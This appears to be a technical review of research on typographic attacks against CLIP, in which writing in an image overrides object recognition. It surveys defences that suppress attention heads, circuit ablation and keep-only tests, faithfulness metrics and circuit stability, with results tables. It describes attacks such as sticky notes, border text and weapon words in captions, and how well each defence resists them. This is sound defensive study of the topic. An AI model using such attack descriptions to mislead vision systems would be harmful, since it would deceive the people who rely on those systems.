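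The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Dyslexify* for 2026. Hufe and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is the first work to address typographic attacks on CLIP through causal interventions. But the 2023 traffic-light experiment by Rajaram and colleagues, which *Dyslexify* doesn't cite, was already a causal intervention by any ordinary definition.

### Finding the heads without labels

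Dyslexify needs labelled images, because it checks accuracy after each head. A group at the University of Virginia has published two ways of choosing heads without that search. In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, scored heads using random directions. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied InceptionV1's car detector.)

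A head's output is a list of numbers, so any direction in that space might stand for some concept. For a random direction, the method asks how much the head's output in that direction would grow if the head paid more attention to patch j:

attribution of patch j = Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

Here Aⱼ is the head's current attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how far the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of Vⱼ over all patches. The researchers add writing at the edge of unlabelled images, so they know which patches contain it. To score a head, they take its average positive attribution on patches with writing and divide it by the sum of that average and the same average for the other patches. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they average it over many random directions. They pick the heads that score unusually high for their layer and turn those heads' attention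 away from the patches. Choosing the heads takes less than a minute per model.

The November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with learned ones. These come from a sparse dictionary trained for each head, a large set of directions of which only a few are active on any image. The paper uses nearly the same text score and adds a clarity score, which needs no inserted writing. The clarity score measures how similar the images that most activate a learned direction are to one another. A direction for ducks activates on pictures that all look alike, whereas one for writing activates on shop signs, book covers and watermarks. Heads with unusually low clarity are therefore likely to carry text.

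They also switch heads off only when needed. On text-free images, they record how strongly each selected head usually contributes to the class token. At test time, they switch a head off only if its contribution exceeds that level by a set number of standard deviations. The table gives their results as the percentage of objects classified correctly, averaged over five models.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | Mixed attacks (RTA-100) | Sticky notes (Disentangling) | Sticky notes (PAINT) | Text edited into ImageNet-100 |
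|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, only when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text score, only when needed | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

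The new scores do better than the older methods on most of the attacks. However, the Dyslexify row comes from Liu and colleagues' own rerun. With the figures that Hufe and colleagues published, Dyslexify averages 72.2% on PAINT, higher than every other row. The averages also don't show that, in the largest model, suppressing the low-clarity heads on every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points. Suppressing them only when needed reduced this loss to 0.4 points. The "label-free" in the title applies only to finding the heads, because the researchers set the threshold for suppressing them by measuring accuracy on attacked images, which requires labels.

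It's unclear whether the learned dictionaries are worth the extra work. On three of the four attack sets, the random directions in the July paper produced gains about as large as the dictionaries did, or slightly larger. The November paper doesn't cite the July one, although the same six people wrote both. The November paper also reports that gradients alone, with no dictionary, rank heads by importance about as well as the text score does. The dictionaries matter more for the clarity score, which needs directions specific to individual heads.

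The November paper's test with random heads is its most useful part for judging the 2023 result. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the set chosen by the clarity score, and suppressed them in the same way. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5 and +8 points. But the best random sets raised it by 12 to 17 points, and in the largest model the best one came within 0.2 points of the chosen set. The random sets also did far more harm on clean images, lowering accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average and by 62 in the worst case. So removing arbitrary parts of CLIP can sometimes weaken an attack considerably, and the damage may show only on clean images. The traffic-light experiment included neither a comparison with random removals nor a test on clean images. Its 84-point rise is still much larger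 than any of the random gains, though a task with only two answers also leaves more room for a large rise.

Liu and colleagues also tested what the text score measures. When they replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads hardly changed in a small model (rank correlation 0.98) and changed moderately in a larger one (0.79). The selected heads respond to anything that looks like writing, even if it is unreadable. In the small model, blank borders produced much of the same ranking, so some of its "text" heads may respond to the edges of the picture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that heavily warped or very faint writing might get past the defence, and they don't measure how much the defence reduces the model's ability to read.

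The benefit mostly disappears in larger systems that answer questions about images. Switching off text heads in the vision encoders of Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL raised accuracy on attacked images by only one to two and a half points, and in InternVL3.5 it made no difference. In one Gemma model, switching off random heads from the same layers helped just as much on two of the three levels of difficulty. These systems pass all the image patches to a language model, so they have no single class token to protect.

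### What the later removals say about the 2023 circuit

For CLIP used as a classifier, these studies support the general idea behind the traffic-light experiment, that one can remove much of the influence of writing and keep nearly all of the ability to recognise objects. This holds across five model sizes and on photographs of real notes. These findings make the 87% figure more believable than it was in 2023.

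These studies provide much less support for the particular neurons that CLA selected. They remove attention heads from transformers, whereas CLA selected channels in what was probably a ResNet, and none of them runs CLA. A successful removal also doesn't show that only one set of parts is correct. In one of the larger transformers, Liu and colleagues got 76.3% on the mixed attacks by suppressing 15 heads and 75.9% by suppressing 24. If text reading is spread over many components, many different selections will weaken the attack, including some that leave out important parts and some that add irrelevant ones. CLA selected a quarter of a layer, which could easily include irrelevant channels and miss important ones.

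## Whether the circuits are sufficient and stable

Rajaram and colleagues did not test whether CLIP can still read a word when only the text neurons that CLA found are kept active, so nobody knows whether those neurons are enough or are only some of the parts it needs.

Rajaram and colleagues left open whether their circuits are sufficient because an intermediate concept may not match any output. That reason is weaker for the CLIP experiment than for the method in general, since CLIP can choose between "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". One of their image sets had these phrases pasted on unrelated photographs, so CLIP could identify the right phrase only by reading it. A keep-only test would have run CLIP on those pictures with the circuit intact and the other neurons in the circuit's layers held at their average values. If CLIP still picked the pasted phrase, the circuit would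 be sufficient for that part of the network.

Researchers who study language models now often run both removal and keep-only tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran both on 75 circuits and compared each with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

### What zeroing does to a network

The result of either test depends on what value the researcher gives to the neurons that are switched off. Rajaram and colleagues used zero in every experiment except the one with bananas. In most convolutional networks, zero is a normal value for a single neuron and means that the pattern it detects is absent. But zeroing perhaps a quarter of a layer, while every other neuron keeps its usual value, may create a combination that no real image produces and that the later layers were never trained to handle.

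*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the normal values of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal value of the point at the disc's right edge with the vertical value of the point at its top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each value is normal on its own. The same holds for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

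An unusual state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate a pathway that is inactive on real inputs, and Grant and colleagues built small examples in which such a pathway produced exactly the behaviour the researcher expected. In CLIP, this would mean accuracy rose because of a side effect of the zeros, not because the text detector was gone. There is no sign that this happened, but the traffic-light experiment could not have detected it.

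*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that unusual states should harm performance much more often than they help. This is more reassuring about keep-only tests, where damage lowers the score, than about the traffic lights, where damaging CLIP's ability to read raises it. Still, 87% is too far above chance for indiscriminate damage to explain it.

### Faithfulness depends on the replacement

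The choice of replacement can change a faithfulness score completely, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They re-tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2, which picks the right name to finish a sentence. The score compares how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone) / (preference in the full model) × 100%

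Wang and colleagues had reported 87% (unrelated to the 87% for CLIP) after replacing the components outside the circuit with their average outputs. When Miller and colleagues varied this method, the score rose if they replaced individual connections instead of whole components. It fell if they used values from another prompt instead of averages, or if they replaced values at every word position instead of only at those the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit put the wrong name ahead.

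Different replacements remove different information. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Swapping in the connection's value from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out.

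This also explains the poor results that Conmy and colleagues got on such models when they used corrupted inputs. Their answer key listed the connections needed under zeroing. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with a key listing the connections needed under swapping, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zeroing a neuron in CLIP removes what it contributes to every picture as well as what it adds when a picture contains text. Replacing its value with its average over pictures without text would remove mainly what it adds for text, which is closer to what "removing the text detector" should mean.

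Later studies still find that the choice of replacement value matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 to find backup heads, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by switching them off one at a time scored 0.603 when the replacement was zeros and 0.753 when it was averages. The paper's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four replacements, so a good method need not be this sensitive to the choice. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests each set of heads by removal and by swapping values in two directions, without assuming that one circuit will suit every test.

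### Comparing CLA's ranking with a rival's

Kwon and colleagues' comparison in ResNet-50 comes closest to a keep-only test of CLA. CLA's ranking of connections gave slightly steeper curves than their own ranking. In one run, they restored the connections, strongest first. This run bears on sufficiency because it measures how much the strongest connections can do before the others are restored.

The result counts in favour of CLA, especially since it comes from a competitor. But the test covered only one block and left the rest of the network intact. That block is also the last one before the output, where neurons are most closely tied to the classes, so the result may not hold for the earlier layer that Rajaram and colleagues pruned in CLIP.

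Kwon and colleagues also object that CLA's single circuit is tied to a class label, but the class label isn't part of the method. CLA accepts any images that share something, such as writing, which is not a class in CLIP.

Kwon and colleagues' own circuits haven't passed a full keep-only test either. Removing the circuits from ResNet-50 lowered the average output score from 17.17 to 6.41, while removing the same number of neurons from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. To show that these neurons are enough, they would have had to remove every neuron outside the circuits, rather than an equal number of them.

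### Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit describes the network poorly if it changes whenever someone picks different example images. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured this kind of variation in language models by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. For circuits made of attention heads and other large components, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts found in at least half of the task's circuits. For circuits made of individual neurons, the median was 3.9%.

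Circuits made of large components were also much less specific to their tasks than neuron circuits. With the same search method, removing another task's large-component circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. These conclusions held when Li and Subramani set the removed components to average values instead of zero.

CLA also selects neurons, and its scores are averages over images, which could hide a lot of variation between images. The problem is probably milder for CLA, because a language model has hundreds of thousands of the kind of neuron that Li and Subramani studied, while a layer of an image network has at most a few thousand channels. Rajaram and colleagues tested stability only by changing k, and they used the same images each time.

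Anani and colleagues deal with the problem by running a circuit-finding method 1,000 times on random subsets of 50 photographs of a class. For each run, they delete each photograph with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20. A neuron enters the final circuit only if they can conclude, with high statistical confidence, that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs. This excludes neurons that rarely appear and also those that appear inconsistently.

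The strictness of the vote gives a guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting a photograph and τ is the required share of the votes, no neuron with a clear vote can change sides after up to r changes to the photographs, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. This means that adding, removing or swapping one photograph won't change the decision on any of those neurons. One photograph out of 50 is a small change, and most users would want to know what happens with 50 entirely different photographs. With 1,000 photographs per class, Anani and colleagues could raise r to 59 and still beat the ordinary method. They also repeated the procedure 40 times and got an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits, but they used the same photographs each time, so this tests only how much the random deletions affect the circuits.

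### Circuits that beat the whole network

Anani and colleagues did run keep-only tests on ResNet-101, setting every channel outside the circuit to zero at the output of each of the four main blocks. The full network had an accuracy of 78%. The ordinary circuits reached their highest accuracy, 83%, with 70% of the neurons, while the voted circuits reached 95% with 34% of the neurons.

The ordinary circuits come from a simpler relative of CLA that scores each neuron's relevance separately and keeps a fixed share of top-scoring neurons in each layer, without CLA's sweeps between layers. The improvement also depends heavily on the setup. With two other ways of scoring neurons, voting raised accuracy by only one or two points on ImageNet, and in a vision transformer the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

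The bigger problem is that they measure each circuit's accuracy only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would therefore score 100%. The full network has to classify images that could come from any of 1,000 classes. The table gives the best accuracy of each, in per cent.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Voted circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
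| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| Blurred images (ImageNet-C) | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| Unusual settings (OOD-CV) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| Images chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| Objects outside the label set (ImageNet-O) | 81 | 93 | 98 |

On ImageNet-A, the circuits score 94%, while the full network scores 7%. Anani and colleagues conclude that voting removes neurons that respond to misleading details. That may partly explain the gap, but zeroing most of the neurons that support the other 999 classes would also make the network predict the remaining class more often.

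ImageNet-O makes this second explanation hard to dismiss. They describe its pictures as showing kinds of object that are not among ImageNet's classes, so none of those classes is correct. The labels are presumably the classes that networks mistake the objects for. A circuit that assigns 98% of such pictures to its own class is not very selective for that class.

A simple check would be to run each circuit on images of other classes and count how often it wrongly predicts its own class. The appendix reports many further experiments, including one in which the stricter vote beats a plain majority vote. But it doesn't include the check on other classes or discuss the objection.

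Other researchers have met the same problem. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of attention heads in a language model that kept the most accuracy on several languages when everything else was set to zero. Removing that set, however, did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the rest may only remove parts that interfere. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* caps faithfulness at the full model's level, on the grounds that a circuit should reproduce what the model does and not improve on it. By that standard, a score of 94% against 7% is a bad sign.

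The language-model results in Anani and colleagues' paper are more convincing, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt and a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same one. When the task was to finish a sentence with the right name, voting cut the circuit from 30% of the connections to 13%, and accuracy stayed at 100%. A keep-only test of CLIP's text circuit would need both "red" and "green" phrases in the test set for the same reason.

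### Circuits from paired images

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) returns to the paired inputs that CLA avoids. Its method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision transformers. It pairs each photograph with a copy in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. Like ACDC, Vi-CD leaves a connection out of the circuit if replacing its value with the one from the edited copy hardly changes the result, which here is the score for the correct class.

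Vi-CD therefore tests sufficiency throughout the search, without using zeros. In ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the circuits kept almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best competing method, which estimates the effect of each replacement from gradients, needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy. Vi-CD is slower, however, because it has to test each connection at least once.

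Żukowska and colleagues also measure accuracy only on the circuit's own class, but their replacement values make a high score harder to get without evidence for that class. Connections outside a zebra circuit carry the values for the same scene without the zebra, so the circuit itself has to supply the evidence for "zebra". The test still doesn't show whether the circuit would mistake a horse for a zebra. They partly address this by joining the circuits of two classes, and report that the combined circuit can distinguish the two classes.

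For typographic attacks, they reversed the pairs, using the picture with writing as the main input and the same picture without writing as the source of replacements. The search therefore looked for connections that let the written word override what the picture shows. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to the test missing from the 2023 paper, because the search itself looks for the parts of CLIP that are enough for the attack to work.

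They then used the circuits as a defence, without switching anything off entirely. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its output with and without writing, which gives a direction v. When CLIP processes a new picture, they change the component's output h to

h − α · max(0, c) · v

where c measures how far h points along v, and α sets the strength. If the output doesn't point in the writing direction, c is zero or negative and nothing changes.

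They tested the defence on OpenCLIP, a publicly trained version of CLIP, with 13 words that worked well as attacks. The table gives percentages before and after the defence.

| Position of the writing | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
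| Along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Żukowska and colleagues chose to report the defence strength at which the attack succeeds 90% less often, so the first column mostly reflects that choice. Clean accuracy is more informative because it shows how much the defence harms ordinary performance. It falls by little more than one point when the defence is against writing on the picture itself, but by about seven points when it is against writing along the border.

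The controls also support the circuits. Changing random connections in the same way lowered accuracy about as much as changing the circuit did, but weakened the attack far less. Using only connections from outside the circuit sometimes made the attack stronger.

Changing random connections helped more in a second experiment, where the attack put words for weapons into captions. The model picked these captions 11.7% of the time without the defence, about 5% with it, and about 9% when random connections were changed instead. So roughly two fifths of the defence's improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

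Żukowska and colleagues also ran the search 20 times per class, using a different set of 128 photographs each time. This stability test was never run on CLA. The overlap between two circuits for the same class was typically 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 to 89 of them. About a third of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs, and those coming from attention heads varied most.

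They accept the differences because they think the network has several partly overlapping circuits that can do the same job, and that a search finds one of them. The evidence fits this reading fairly well, since they tuned the search so that circuits would keep over 80% of the model's performance. But the overlap grew steadily as they raised the number of photographs from 8 to 128, and they acknowledge that small differences during the search can compound. Some of the variation is probably noise.

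The typographic defence also suggests that the alternative circuits are not fully independent. If CLIP had a second complete circuit for reading, the attack should still have worked through it after the first was weakened, but the attack almost stopped working. The circuits probably share their most important connections. Running CLA on several different sets of text images would show whether the neurons it finds include the ones with these shared connections.
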